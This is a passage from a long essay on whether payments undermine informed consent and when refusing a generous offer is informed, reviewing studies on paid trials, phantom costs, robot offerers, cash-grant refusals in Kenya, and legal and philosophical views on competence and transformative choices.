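If people respond the same way to different levels of risk, that doesn't necessarily mean they misjudged the risks. For $10 million, Ana might sensibly join a trial with either a 5% or a 10% chance of injury. An experimenter who offered her both trials would see the same response to each, even if she understood the difference perfectly.

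Many people who oversee research object to any payment that persuades someone to join a study. Largent, Grady and colleagues surveyed 610 of them for *Money, Coercion, and Undue Inducement* (2012), and Millum and Garnett took their figures on coercion from the same survey. Almost all (98%) agreed that a payment is undue influence if it distorts how people weigh risks and benefits. But 81% also agreed that it is undue influence if it gets people to join when they otherwise wouldn't. By the second standard, almost any wage would be undue influence. Largent and colleagues doubt that anyone would call it undue influence when a bioethicist gives a talk because it pays $1,000. They suspect that many respondents hold research to a special standard, perhaps because those respondents think volunteers should act from altruism.

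The respondents were also inconsistent about coercion. Most agreed in the abstract that a payment coerces people who feel they have no reasonable alternative. They then read about Mary, who has lost her job and joins a malaria vaccine trial because she feels she has no reasonable alternative. Only 24% thought she was coerced, though 64% thought she was unduly influenced. 85% were at least somewhat concerned that substantial payments in general could stop people thinking clearly about a study's risks.

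### Hypothetical trials and an invented pill

Bentley and Thacker (2004), in *The influence of risk and monetary payment on the research participation decision making process*, gave students at five American pharmacy schools the recruitment notice and consent form for a hypothetical study. They used three levels of risk and three levels of payment, and each student saw one combination. Higher pay made students more willing to join at every level of risk, but it didn't seem to make them overlook the risks. Higher pay did have some effect on whether they would hide that they had broken the study's restrictions. These students probably understand the risks of drugs better than most people do, and they weren't actually going to take any drugs.

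A high payment can make a study look more dangerous. In one of three experiments with Americans recruited online or in a north-eastern city, Cryder, London and colleagues (*Informative inducement*, 2010) offered $25, $100 or $1,000 for a study that involved either giving blood or having magnetic pulses applied to the brain. People were more willing to join for $1,000, but they also thought the study was riskier and spent longer reading about the risks. *Attitudes Toward Payment for Research Participation*, a US survey of 292 people living with HIV, also found that respondents associated higher payments with higher risks.

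Bentley and Thacker hadn't found that link. *Pill or bill*, a paper on how payment affects the perceived risk of trials, suggests the difference may come from how each team measured risk, since Cryder's team asked only a broad question about how risky the study would be. Neither team found the effect that people worried about undue inducement would expect, which is that more money makes a study look safer.

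Pay isn't a very good guide to risk. *When money talks* (2020) cites a survey in which only about a third of research institutes said they considered the expected risk when setting payments, while 87% said they paid for people's time. In WashU's *Human guinea pigs link pay and risk levels*, George Loewenstein, one of Cryder's co-authors, concluded that people assume low-paying studies aren't risky. So a board that keeps payments low to protect volunteers may falsely reassure them. The price would be an even worse guide for Ana, because a mind with $10 trillion could pay $10 million for something harmless.

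Noticing risks takes attention, which people don't always have. In *Does incentivising pill-taking 'crowd out' risk-information processing?*, Mantzari, Vogt and Marteau (2014) recruited 275 people, mostly students, for a supposed trial of Modagil, a memory pill they had invented, with side effects modelled on those of a real drug. They offered participants travel expenses alone or with an extra £25 or £1,000, and asked about half of them to remember a five-digit number while they read.

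| Payment | Average time on the risk page, nothing to remember | Average time while remembering five digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 seconds | 133 seconds |
| £25 | 67 seconds | 61 seconds |
| £1,000 | 304 seconds | 49 seconds |

People with nothing to remember read for longer when the payment was higher. Among those who had to remember a number, people offered money read for less time than people offered none. If this holds more widely, Ana might read a $10 million offer closely in a quiet week and skim it in a busy one. But the reading times are hard to interpret, because they varied so much at £1,000 that a few people may have left the page open, and because it isn't obvious why unpaid people read for longer when they had a number to remember.

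The other results are more reassuring. The £1,000 offer raised the share willing to take the pill from 67% to 84%, but people offered more money didn't think the pill was safer, and they remembered its side effects about as well as people offered less. Mantzari and colleagues suggest that the side effects, such as headaches, may have been too easy to remember for extra reading to help.

### Paying patients to join real trials

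In 2004, Scott Halpern, a doctor and ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues found that higher payments make people more willing to join trials. In 2021, he and another team published a stronger test, with patients who were deciding whether to join one of two real trials. One trial compared ways of helping people with depression stop smoking, and the other tried to get hospital patients walking. The researchers randomly assigned each patient an offer of no money, a smaller sum or a larger one.

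| Trial | Joined for nothing | Joined for the smaller sum | Joined for the larger sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking (654 patients) | 21.8% | 35.9% ($200) | 47.1% ($500) |
| Walking in hospital (642 patients) | 45.4% | 48.1% ($100) | 43.0% ($300) |

Each patient also rated the trial's risk on a ten-point scale. If money makes people ignore danger, the risk they perceive should deter them less when the payment is larger. Halpern's team found no evidence of this in either trial. Larger payments also had no significant effect on how well patients understood the trial, how risky they thought it was, or how long they spent on the risk sections of the consent form.

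Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021), in *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, welcomed the data but questioned how Halpern's team defined undue inducement. The team decided in advance that only an odds ratio of 2 or more would count. In Ngo and colleagues' example, 40% of patients join when they think the risk is low, whether or not they are paid. When they think the risk is high, 40% of paid patients still join, but only 25% of unpaid patients do. That would count as undue inducement, but it wouldn't if 26% of the unpaid patients joined. An experiment can't show where the threshold should be, because that depends on how much inducement is acceptable.

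The upper confidence limits for the odds ratio were 1.15 and 0.99, both well below the line. Read in the same way, a ratio of 1.15 would mean that about 37% of unpaid patients joined at high risk, instead of 40%. A more serious weakness is that the money doesn't seem to have persuaded people to join the walking trial at all, so that trial provides little evidence about whether people who join for money ignore the risks. Both trials were also fairly safe. Halpern told The Hospitalist that the results should end worries about "moderate incentives in low-risk trials", which is a much narrower claim than that money never distorts judgement.

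In June 2026, Benson, Patel and colleagues reanalysed the same two trials in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* and found that payment was associated with smaller gaps in enrolment between Black and White patients. This finding is relevant to whether payment is fair, but people can enrol in more equal numbers and still misjudge the risk.

Poorer volunteers facing a more alarming procedure also seem to have thought about the danger. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study* describes Kenyan volunteers who agreed to let researchers infect them with malaria. Cash was a main reason for joining, but they also considered the risks. They felt reassured because they knew the disease and its treatment, trusted the research staff, and had some awareness of the rules that protect volunteers. Ana would have less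 basis for judging the risk if the mind's treatment were new and nobody independent had reviewed it.

### Paying students to eat insects

These studies measure what people believe about risks, or how they react to them, but not whether they choose well by their own standards. Ambuehl (*An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, 2024) tested whether people do by offering 671 American students either $3 or $30 to eat insects such as mealworms, silkworm pupae and mole crickets. The students knew both sums and that chance had decided which one they got, so unlike Cryder's participants, they couldn't take a high payment as a sign that something was wrong.

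Before deciding, 400 of the students chose to watch either a video about why they might want to try eating insects or one about why they might not. At $3, 81% chose the encouraging video, compared with 89% at $30. Raising the payment from $3 to $30 increased the share who agreed to eat the insects from 38% to 71% among these students, and from 36% to 59% among students who had no access to videos. The larger increase among students with a video suggests that some used it to persuade themselves to eat the insects, though the difference could be due to chance.

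Up to this point the students had read only a short description of the insects. Ambuehl then made them look at, touch and smell each one, and asked for the least they would now accept to eat it. Someone who had agreed to $30 but now wanted $45 had made a $15 mistake. About a fifth of choices were mistakes when the offer was $3, but just under a tenth were when it was $30. This is partly because a student who turns out to need $10 was wrong to accept $3 but right to accept $30.

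A cap on payments makes sense only if the deal is acceptable at $3 and not at $30. Ambuehl tested whether any weighting of losses against gains would produce this result. The $3 deal did more good than harm only if a dollar lost counted less than about a quarter as much as a dollar gained. The $30 deal did more good than harm unless a dollar lost counted at least 1.6 to 11 times as much as a dollar gained, depending on the method. Someone who cares enough about losses could ban both deals, but nobody could consistently allow the $3 deal and ban the $30 one.

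The range is wide partly because the payment or the videos might have affected the prices students named at the end. Ambuehl therefore also used prices from students who had seen no video and been offered $3. By that measure, the higher payment increased losses as well as gains, but a cap still made no sense.

### Why it can be rational to look for encouragement

Ambuehl argues that a perfectly rational person would also choose the encouraging video more often when the pay was higher, so the students' choices don't show that they were deceiving themselves. Someone with limited time to learn might join when they should have refused, or refuse when they should have joined. Higher pay makes the first mistake less serious and the second more serious, so it makes more sense to look for information that might reveal a reason to join.

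Ambuehl's second experiment shows how this works. In it, 58 students in Germany received €110 each and were offered €20, €30, €70 or €80 to accept a 50% chance of losing €100. Before deciding, they chose one of two computerised advisors. The Bold Advisor recommended the gamble whenever no loss was coming, and half the time when one was. The Cautious Advisor advised against it whenever a loss was coming, and half the time when none was.

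In one version, participants kept the payment even if they lost the €100. With €80 on offer, someone who follows the Bold Advisor gains €80 half the time, loses a net €20 a quarter of the time, and otherwise stays out. That is an average gain of €35. The same calculation for each payment gives these averages:

| Payment | Following the Bold Advisor | Following the Cautious Advisor |
|---|---|---|
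| €20 | -€10.00 | €5.00 |
| €30 | -€2.50 | €7.50 |
| €70 | €27.50 | €17.50 |
| €80 | €35.00 | €20.00 |

Someone who cares only about average winnings should switch to the Bold Advisor once the payment passes €50. They will then lose the €100 a quarter of the time, which never happens with the Cautious Advisor. So as the payment rises, people might seek more encouragement and lose more often, even if every choice is sensible.

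Participants did choose the Bold Advisor more often at the higher payments (47%, against 30% at the lower ones), but they weren't perfectly rational. The true chance of avoiding a loss was 50%, so their estimates after hearing the advice should have averaged 50%, whichever advisor they chose. They averaged 48.9% when the payment was €30 or less, but 56.6% when it was €70 or more, which is the clearest sign in any of these studies that money made people too optimistic.

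The optimism did little damage in the experiment. Ambuehl later offered participants plain lotteries with the same odds and prizes as the gambles they had accepted, and counted an acceptance as a mistake if the participant would rather pay to avoid the lottery. Just under 20% of decisions were mistakes at the lower payments and slightly more at the higher ones, while the gains grew a great deal. Ambuehl got similar results from another 348 people playing for less money, including when losses came three months after the payment, and a cap on payments was never the best policy.

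### Complicated deals

Higher pay also affects who accepts. In *Who Opts In?*, Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2022) paid people €2, €6 or €10 to accept an even chance of losing either nothing or €12. Participants could work out the outcome beforehand by checking a list of sums. In a list of 60, for example, 35 correct answers meant they would lose nothing and 25 meant they would lose €12. They could check as many sums as they liked, but checking took more effort for some people than for others.

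Raising the payment from €2 to €10 increased participation by just under 15 percentage points when there were 25 sums to check, and by more than 45 points when there were 100. People who find it hard to learn about a deal end up with weaker views about whether it suits them, so money sways them more easily. Higher payments therefore attracted disproportionately many people who found the task difficult. Participants with the lowest scores on cognitive tasks were 7.8 points more likely than those with the highest to accept a deal and be disappointed, but they were also 8.8 points more likely to refuse one that would have paid off.

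This is compatible with the insect experiment, because a higher payment can make people better off on average even if fewer of those who accept know what they are agreeing to. That should bother anyone who thinks consent has to be informed, though an economist who counts only gains and losses may not mind. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that payment can conflict with understanding, and that the conflict is worse when the payment is larger or the deal is harder to learn about. If so, the mind's offer to change what Ana wants is more worrying than its offer for her land, because the land offer is easy to understand.

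### What about life-changing sums?

No experiment has come close to offering people a hundred times their wealth. *The effectiveness of incentives for research participation* (2022), a review of randomised trials, found only six suitable papers, with 6,253 participants and payments of $2 to $500. A more recent review, *Research exploring monetary incentives for recruiting and retaining participants*, gives the same range as its example of what trials might pay. $500 is 0.5% of Ana's wealth, and the mind is offering her 20,000 times that amount.

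Ambuehl has a good reason for thinking small sums can still be informative. If an offer is so good that a clear-headed person would accept it, accepting isn't a mistake, so there is no undue inducement. So the payment and the drawback need to be of similar importance, as $30 and a plate of crickets are for many students. By the same reasoning, Ana's trial raises the problem only if it is dangerous enough to make a sensible person hesitate at $10 million.

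But a small error of judgement does much more harm when the stakes are high. Ambuehl's participants were seven percentage points too optimistic at the higher payments, which could cost someone a few euros. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, Ana should take $10 million only if her chance of falling to $1,000 is no more than about 50%. If she were as over-optimistic as the participants, she would accept a true risk of 57%, which on that scale is as bad for her as losing $47,000 of her $100,000 for certain.

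Another of Halpern's teams surveyed people about imaginary offers of larger sums for donating a kidney. HealthDay's *Concerns About Paid Kidney Donors May Be Unfounded* gives the sample as 409 rail and trolley passengers in Philadelphia, 342 of them eligible to donate. American Medical News (2010) reported that among those earning $20,000 a year or less, 29.8% said they would donate for nothing, 44.1% for $10,000 and 47.9% for $100,000. Among those earning more than $100,000, the figures were 15.2%, 27.5% and 31.3%. As the risk of kidney failure rose, people became less willing to donate, whatever the payment.

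For the poorest group, $100,000 was at least five years' income, yet more than half still refused. Raising the payment from $10,000 to $100,000 persuaded only about 4% more people in each group. This counts against the idea that everyone becomes reckless once a sum is large enough, but the offers were hypothetical, which made them easy to turn down.

People who have sold kidneys give a gloomier picture. Mantzari and colleagues cite studies of sellers in India and Pakistan, most of whom were very poor and sold to pay off debts. Most wouldn't recommend that others sell a kidney. We can't tell from their regret alone whether they ignored the risks because of the money, had poor information, or knew the risks and saw no other way to deal with the debt.

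Contestants on television game shows sometimes make real choices over life-changing sums, so their choices could also be evidence of whether people remain consistent when the stakes are that high. But contestants usually know the odds and can lose only prize money they didn't have that morning, whereas Ana would be risking her health on odds she might not understand.

Very large stakes might also affect people in ways that these experiments couldn't detect. Ambuehl mentions choking under pressure, when people do a task worse because so much depends on it. Ana doesn't have to perform well to be paid, but she has to think well, and that may be harder with $10 million at stake. The experiments also provide little evidence about people who see the risk clearly and want to refuse but still can't turn down the money, which is the group that worries Al and colleagues.

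The experiments seem to give Ana fairly good reason to trust her judgement about a modest payment for a well-understood risk. They give her some reason to trust it about the trial, if she has time to think and someone independent has checked the odds. They give her very little reason to trust it about the permanent change in what she wants. Ambuehl's method is to ask for a price again afterwards, which wouldn't reveal a mistake if the change had altered how she judges the price.

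## Is refusing a very generous offer an informed choice?

Researchers who study payment mostly look for people who accept offers they should have refused, but people can also refuse offers they should have accepted. If Ana turns down $10 million for her plot because she is wrongly certain there is a catch, her false belief has cost her a fortune. Some experiments suggest that people refuse certain offers because they are so generous, even when a robot makes them.

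### Why people turn down free money

A student approached strangers on a university campus with a box of chocolate-chip cookies, saying that he and his friends had some left over. He offered some strangers a cookie, and others a cookie plus $2 for eating it. The share who ate a cookie was 39.4% without the money and 20.5% with it. Many of those who refused thought something was wrong with the cookies.

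Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray (2024), in *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs*, ran ten experiments of this sort on 4,205 people in the United States and Iran. "Phantom costs" are the hidden drawbacks or motives that people infer from an offer. These costs may be real, but they are unstated, so the recipient has to guess what they are.

In the other nine experiments, people imagined an offer. In three, a stranger offered $100 to someone who would eat an ice cream sandwich, let him into an apartment building, or accept a lift home from the airport. Each time, the money made people less willing, and they wrote about poison, robbery and kidnapping.

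For a construction job that normally pays $15 an hour, people became keener as the wage rose to $35, then less keen as it rose further. On a scale from -10 to +10, their willingness to take the job averaged 4.1 at $15 and 0.6 at $960. Iranians who imagined being cleaners were keenest at double the normal wage and much less keen at twenty times the normal wage. By American standards that top wage was only about $24 an hour, so people's suspicion seems to depend on how far an offer departs from the usual price, not on its absolute size.

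The theory behind these results is that people expect strangers who do business with them to look after their own interests. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent’s Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, break the process into five steps:

1. Someone makes an offer that is more generous than self-interest would lead the recipient to expect.
2. The recipient looks for a reason that would explain it.
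3. If no reason seems good enough, the recipient becomes suspicious and infers hidden motives or risks.
4. The recipient weighs the benefits against all the costs, including the inferred ones.
5. The recipient accepts if the benefits seem greater.

More money can make an offer less attractive. If an extra dollar makes someone imagine two dollars' worth of extra trouble, they are right, given what they believe, to like the offer less.

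People are more willing to accept a very generous offer if they are given a good reason for it, even when the reason is bad news. In one experiment, people chose between flights in Indonesia, two of which cost more than $200. They were much less willing to take a third flight when it cost $15 than when it cost $205. They became more willing again if a guidebook explained that the $15 airline had tiny, uncomfortable seats, presumably because they had been imagining something worse. In another experiment, a woman in a park offered people $20 to walk down a particular path. They were more willing if she explained that she was on a game show and would win if they did it. But each explanation restored only about half of the willingness lost because of the strange price.

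The digital mind could truthfully tell Ana that $10 million is a millionth of its wealth. That would explain how it can afford the money, but not why it offers a hundred times the market price when $200,000 might be enough, so she may well keep looking for a reason.

Vonasch and colleagues found that distrustful people inferred more phantom costs from a slightly high wage, while trusting people hardly reacted to it. They also suggest, without testing it, that desperate people may overlook phantom costs because they are thinking about the money. If so, Ana might accept a dishonest offer when she is destitute, even though she might refuse an honest one when she is comfortable.

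### When a robot makes the offer

Vonasch and colleagues expected a generous robot or AI to arouse less suspicion if people didn't see it as a conscious agent with interests of its own. Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024), in *Too good to be true*, repeated the cookie experiment with a man and with Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall. Online, 466 Americans read the offer and saw a picture. Another 224 people, nearly all of them students, met the man or the robot at a university in New Zealand, where an experimenter secretly controlled the robot from a nearby table. These are the shares who accepted:

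| Who made the offer | Cookie alone | Cookie and $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man, online | 25.6% | 11.9% |
| Robot, online | 53.1% | 39.8% |
| Man, in person | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| Robot, in person | 60.7% | 30.0% |

The $2 put people off in all four comparisons. Online, the robot did much better than the man, partly because many people had a rule against taking food from strangers and applied it less often to a robot. In person there was no clear difference, but the comparison is shaky because the people who stopped for the robot may have been unusually curious or trusting. The helpers counted 388 passers-by who noticed the robot and walked on, against 17 for the man.

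People can be suspicious of an offer and still accept it if the gain is large enough. Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025), in *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, asked 855 Americans to imagine buying a used car worth about $30,000. The seller, either a man called Tim or a robot called Salesbot, took 5% or 85% off the list price, bringing it to $29,900 or $5,000. The larger discount made people more suspicious of the car, the seller and the dealership's manager, but it also made them more likely to buy. The odds of buying were 2.8 times as high at $5,000 as at $29,900 when Tim was selling, and 7.5 times as high when Salesbot was.

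Participants who read that the seller set its own prices thought it more self-interested, and were more suspicious of its motives, than those who read that it had to clear prices with the manager. This made no clear difference to whether they bought the car. Participants also thought Tim far more self-interested than Salesbot (5.3 against 2.8 on a seven-point scale), and were more suspicious of him at the large discount. A digital mind with its own fortune and aims would have more in common with an independent Tim than with a robot that works for a car dealer, so people might be more suspicious of it than they were of Salesbot.

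Lebrun and colleagues' study of anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in nonhuman things, tested whether looks matter. They showed each of 664 Americans a picture of a man or one of five robots, ranging from Jibo, which hardly looks human, to Geminoid, a close copy of the man. The man or robot pointed out a free parking space and, in half the cases, also offered $10 for parking there. The $10 raised average suspicion from 3.1 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale and made people less likely to park. These effects were about the same for all six. With or without the money, people were most suspicious of the man, then Geminoid, then the other four robots, which were roughly level.

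Participants were also less suspicious of offerers they rated as more human, which surprised the researchers. The result probably arose because the rating combined several qualities. People were more suspicious of an offerer that seemed creepy or, to a lesser extent, alive, and less suspicious of one that seemed friendly or rational. This is a little alarming, because a digital mind could presumably choose its own face and voice. Lebrun and colleagues point out that a designer who deliberately made a robot seem less suspicious in these ways could be hiding bad intentions.

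In the cookie experiment, the robot oddly said it had been eating with friends. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (HRI is human-robot interaction), put the same scenario to 292 Americans and asked how plausible that claim was. They rated it 5.5 out of 7 for a man and 2.8 for a robot. People who found the story more plausible suspected the offerer less, trusted it more and were likelier to eat the cookie. But the researchers measured plausibility without varying it, so the link may exist only because trusting people believe more of what they hear. The $2 had no clear effect on acceptance this time, and earlier attempts to repeat the cookie result had also produced conflicting results, according to the paper.

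Generosity makes people suspicious fairly reliably, but it makes them refuse only some of the time. Whether they refuse depends on how much they stand to gain, and these experiments can't show what would happen at $10 million. Most of the offers were imaginary, and the real ones involved a cookie and a coin, so people lost almost nothing by being careful.

### Households that refused a year's income

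GiveDirectly, an American charity, gives cash to poor households. Its standard grant in western Kenya was $1,000, roughly a year's pay, with nothing required in return. According to GiveDirectly's *Refusals in Kenya* (2016), more than 95% of those offered a grant in Siaya County accepted it. But when the charity started work in Homa Bay County in 2015, about 45% of the households it spoke to there and in nearby areas refused.

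The charity found that most of them were sceptical. They couldn't believe that a new organisation would give away so much for nothing, and rumours linked the money to cults and devil worship. GiveDirectly sent out a team to talk to communities, went on the radio, and asked local leaders and past recipients to vouch for it. In parts of one area, refusals fell from 80% to 20% within two months, but in another they stayed at around 40%.

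The anthropologist Mario Schmidt, who had worked in the area for years, went back to ask why people refused. In *The gift of free money* (2022), he finds people's misunderstanding of the grant less puzzling than the fact that nobody could tell them who was giving it or why. He draws on fifteen long interviews with people who had accepted, people who had refused, people who weren't eligible, and former field officers. Some of the rumours were plainly false, such as those about banknotes that turned into snakes and phones with a direct line to the devil. A local politician had spread such stories after failing to become the charity's public face.

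It was more reasonable to suspect that the charity wasn't telling people everything. Many people thought that the money had conditions that the donors hadn't announced yet. In Siaya, some chiefs had told recipients to spend the money on iron roofs because the donors wouldn't come back otherwise. Field officers had shown people a brochure of possible uses for the money, and everyone Schmidt interviewed remembered only respectable ones, such as houses and cattle. Millicent Ouma was still waiting for her grant three years after a field officer told her that it would come soon. She was in the control group of an experiment and was never going to get one.

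A few people didn't want the money even if the offer was genuine. One man told Schmidt that his father and his church had taught him never to take anything for nothing, and then turned down the $5 Schmidt offered him for the interview. Mary Akoth, a Kenyan woman, told PBS that nobody can be comfortable taking money they haven't worked for.

False beliefs also led people to accept. Many people in Siaya thought that Barack Obama, whose father came from the county, was behind the grants, and field officers told Schmidt that this helped the programme win acceptance. So the 95% who said yes in Siaya weren't necessarily better informed than the 45% who said no around Homa Bay. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common each reason was, but they show that we can't infer people's reasons from the refusal rate alone.

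### Mistake, suspicion and principle

A refusal is informed if the person understands the offer's terms, its risks and what they are giving up. It helps to ask whether Ana would still refuse if she knew the truth. If she refuses because she thinks the mind will use her plot to summon the devil, she would probably change her answer, so her refusal isn't informed. If she refuses because she promised her father never to sell, the truth about the mind makes no difference. She also needn't be wrong about anything if she just dislikes feeling indebted. The psychologist Rachel McCloy suggests this as another reason people turn down generosity in Scientific American's *Phantom Costs Explain Why Some Deals Seem ‘Too Good to Be True’*.

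Principles and factual beliefs can be hard to separate. Schmidt describes an older belief in the region about "bitter money", such as money from selling ancestral land. People thought that if a family used it to pay for a marriage, the cattle might die or the bride might be infertile. Someone who refuses to sell land for that reason has a moral view about land and a factual belief about cattle. Good evidence about the cattle might or might not change their mind, and they may not know which until they hear it.

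The test gives the wrong answer when Ana can't find out whether the offer is honest. Suppose she thinks only 1% of offers like this are honest, and that a dishonest mind would leave her with $1,000. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, she should accept only if the chance of honesty is at least about 50%, so she should refuse. If the mind is in fact honest, she has missed $10 million, but she knew what she would be giving up if the offer were genuine and sensibly concluded that it probably wasn't.

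Good evidence of honesty is something that honest minds provide much more often than dishonest ones. Suppose every honest mind gives a believable reason for its generosity, and half of the dishonest ones invent one. Hearing such a reason should raise Ana's estimate that the mind is honest from 1% to only about 2%. Suppose instead that every honest mind puts the money in her bank before she signs anything, and only one dishonest mind in 200 does that. Seeing the money there should raise her estimate from 1% to about 67%, and she should accept.

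A reason that satisfies people may therefore be poor evidence. The woman in the park persuaded more people to take her path by mentioning a game show, but a robber could have told the same story. A digital mind that understood people well could be especially good at giving reasons that sound good enough. If Ana stays suspicious after hearing one, she may be better informed than someone who feels reassured.

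### What should someone who refuses be told?

American courts have considered whether doctors must tell patients the risks of refusing care. Claude Thomas, Rena Truman's family doctor for six years, recommended a smear test but never told her what could happen if she didn't have one. She died of cervical cancer, and her children sued. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), the Supreme Court of California decided by four votes to three that his silence might have breached his duty to her. In *Arato v. Avedon* (1993), the same court described *Truman* as holding that a doctor's duty of care includes disclosing the material risks of refusing a recommended treatment, and that the trial judge should have told the jury so.

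Thomas's own testimony in *Truman v. Thomas* shows why the information mattered. He said that he had twice offered to do the test and let Truman pay later, but that she refused because of the cost and because she didn't feel like having it. Those are good reasons to skip an unimportant test. Thomas's offer dealt with her objection about cost, but she still didn't know that she might be risking her life by refusing.

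The dissenting judges in *Truman v. Thomas* accepted that explaining one smear test might be little trouble, but objected that the new duty went far beyond that. In *Scalere v. Stenson* (1989), however, a California appeal court held that a doctor who hadn't proposed further treatment had no duty to disclose the risks of going without it.

The mind may have a similar duty to Ana. In *Truman*, the court repeated several grounds for the doctor's duty from an earlier case, including that patients usually know much less than doctors and that a sane adult has the right to decide what happens to their own body. Both grounds apply to Ana's trial, where the gap in knowledge could be far wider. The burden of explaining things, which worried the dissenters, would be trivial for the mind.

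But the court also relied on the fact that patients depend on their doctors and trust them, which gives doctors a stronger duty than people have in an ordinary business deal. A doctor is supposed to be on the patient's side, while the mind is a buyer. If it keeps explaining what Ana could do with $10 million, it is making a sales pitch, not giving a warning like a doctor who explains the risks of going without a smear test. The mind should probably tell her once, in plain terms, what she would be giving up, correct any mistake it notices, and answer her questions. It should tell her more if refusing is dangerous in itself, for instance if she is ill and the trial is her only chance of treatment. If she is comfortable and healthy, refusing mainly means that her life carries on as before, which she knows more about than the mind does.

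### Does refusing take more competence than accepting?

Information only helps people who can understand and weigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* explains that the law in many Western countries presumes that adults can make their own medical decisions. Philosophers usually treat this ability as specific to a task, so a confused patient might be able to choose lunch but not decide whether to have an operation.

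Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in their 1989 book *Deciding for Others* that the standard should also depend on what is at stake. Suppose a feverish patient has meningitis, and antibiotics will almost certainly cure it. If he accepts them, a rough idea of what is going on is enough. If he refuses, he may die, so his doctors should make sure he understands much more before they let him go home. On this view, he can be competent to accept the treatment but, at the same time, not competent to refuse it. Feinberg reasons in much the same way when he sets a higher standard of voluntariness for riskier choices.

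Mark Wicclair objected in a 1991 article, *Patient Decision-Making Capacity and Risk*, that it is very odd to call a patient competent to accept treatment but not to refuse it. Accepting and refusing are answers to the same question, and to give either one competently, the patient has to understand what will happen with the antibiotics and without them. If he understands enough to say yes, it is hard to see what further ability he needs to say no. There is also a danger that doctors will question patients' competence only when they dislike the answer.

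Buchanan and Brock have a reasonable reply. They are asking how much risk of a mistake we should tolerate before leaving someone to live, or die, with the result, and they don't claim that saying no is a harder mental task. But a critic can accept this and still reject the double standard. When a lot is at stake, doctors could look for stronger evidence that the patient has the ordinary ability to decide, rather than demand a greater ability, and they could do this whether he says yes or no.

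On Buchanan and Brock's view, how competent someone must be to make a choice depends on how its expected results compare with those of the alternatives. They were writing about patients, for whom refusing is usually the more dangerous choice. For the trial and the change in Ana's wants, accepting seems more dangerous, so at first their view requires more competence to accept than to refuse. But refusing also means giving up $10 million. If the mind raised its offer to $10 billion, she would give up even more by refusing and would need to be more competent for her "no" to count, though a buyer shouldn't be able to weaken someone's refusal just by bidding higher.

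Wicclair's view avoids this problem, since the price doesn't change what Ana is able to understand. Buchanan and Brock could avoid it too, by counting only harms that leave her worse off than she is now, not gains she misses. That would work if Ana is comfortable, but the case is harder if she is destitute, because she may starve if she refuses, and somebody should make sure she understands this.

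### Choices nobody can value in advance

Ana might be competent and well informed and still be unable to tell whether a permanent change in what she wants would be good for her. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices are like this. One of her examples is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and say they love it, but also say you can't understand what it is like until you are one. A more ordinary example is having a first child.

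Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches you something you could have learned only by having it and also changes what you care about most. The usual way to make a rational choice is to give each possible outcome a value, multiply that value by the outcome's probability, and pick the option with the highest total. If the value depends on what the outcome will be like for you, and you can't know that beforehand, you can't calculate the total.

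Refusing is therefore as hard to justify as accepting. Suppose Ana rates her present life at 0. She should accept if life after the change would be worth 5 to her, and refuse if it would be worth -5. If she can't put any number on it, she can't show that she is right to stay as she is. In Paul's story, the person who turns down the vampires is also guessing, even though staying the same feels safer because it is familiar.

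Richard Pettigrew, among others, has replied that Ana can treat the value of the new life as one more thing she is unsure about. If she thinks it is equally likely to be worth 5 or -15, its average value is -5 and she should refuse. She could base those guesses on what other people say about the change. Paul doubts that she could learn enough from their reports about how her own life would go. Reports from people who have sold the same change are even weaker evidence, because their wants have changed too.

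Pettigrew's reply seems right when the only difficulty is that Ana doesn't know what the new life is like. It works less well when the change also alters the standard she uses to judge her life. If the mind wants her to stop caring about her home town, the later Ana might rate her life at 5, while the present Ana would rate the same life at -15, and both might have all the facts. Averaging the two ratings assumes they measure the same thing.

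Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to find out what they would become. Ana may not want to. She may also have reasons to refuse that don't depend on what the change would feel like or how happy she would be afterwards. She loves her town, she has promised to look after her brother, and she doesn't want a buyer to redesign her. Not every permanent change raises Paul's problem, either. If the mind offered to remove her craving for cigarettes, she could probably judge that offer quite well beforehand.

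### When Ana says no

Ana can easily make an informed decision to turn down the offer for her land. She should know that the money is real, that selling the plot is the whole deal, and roughly what $10 million would do for her. Invested at 3%, it would bring in $300,000 a year, three times the value of everything she owns now. She might still keep the plot because her grandparents are buried there. She might also refuse because she has guessed that the mind would pay far more, in which case she objects only to the price. If she refuses only because she is sure the money is fake, the mind can let her check.

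Whether a refusal to join the trial is informed depends more on what Ana knows about the risks. She should know how likely she is to be injured, how badly, and who besides the mind has checked. The high pay itself may mislead her, since people tend to take it as a sign of danger. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the trial will ruin her health, when the true figure is 2%. She is badly misinformed, but she may still be reasonable if nobody she has reason to trust has told her the true figure. She could also know that the risk is 2% and refuse because she doesn't want strangers experimenting on her body.

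She can't expect to know what life would be like after the change in what she wants, and it would be unfair to call her refusal uninformed for that reason. By that standard, nobody has ever made an informed decision about having children. Her refusal is informed if she knows which of her wants would change, whether anyone could reverse the change, and what might go wrong, and then decides she would rather stay as she is.

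Even if the mind is certain that one of these refusals is a mistake, it can't go ahead without consent. If a man refuses to lend his car because he wrongly thinks his friend can't drive, the friend may show him a licence but may not take the car, because the man still hasn't given permission. In the same way, if Ana refuses to sell her plot because of a false rumour, the mind has a good reason to correct the rumour but no right to take the plot and leave her $10 million.

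If Ana were too confused to refuse the offer, she would also be too confused to accept it. Someone else would have to decide for her, as doctors sometimes do for an unconscious patient who needs surgery, and that person shouldn't be the buyer.

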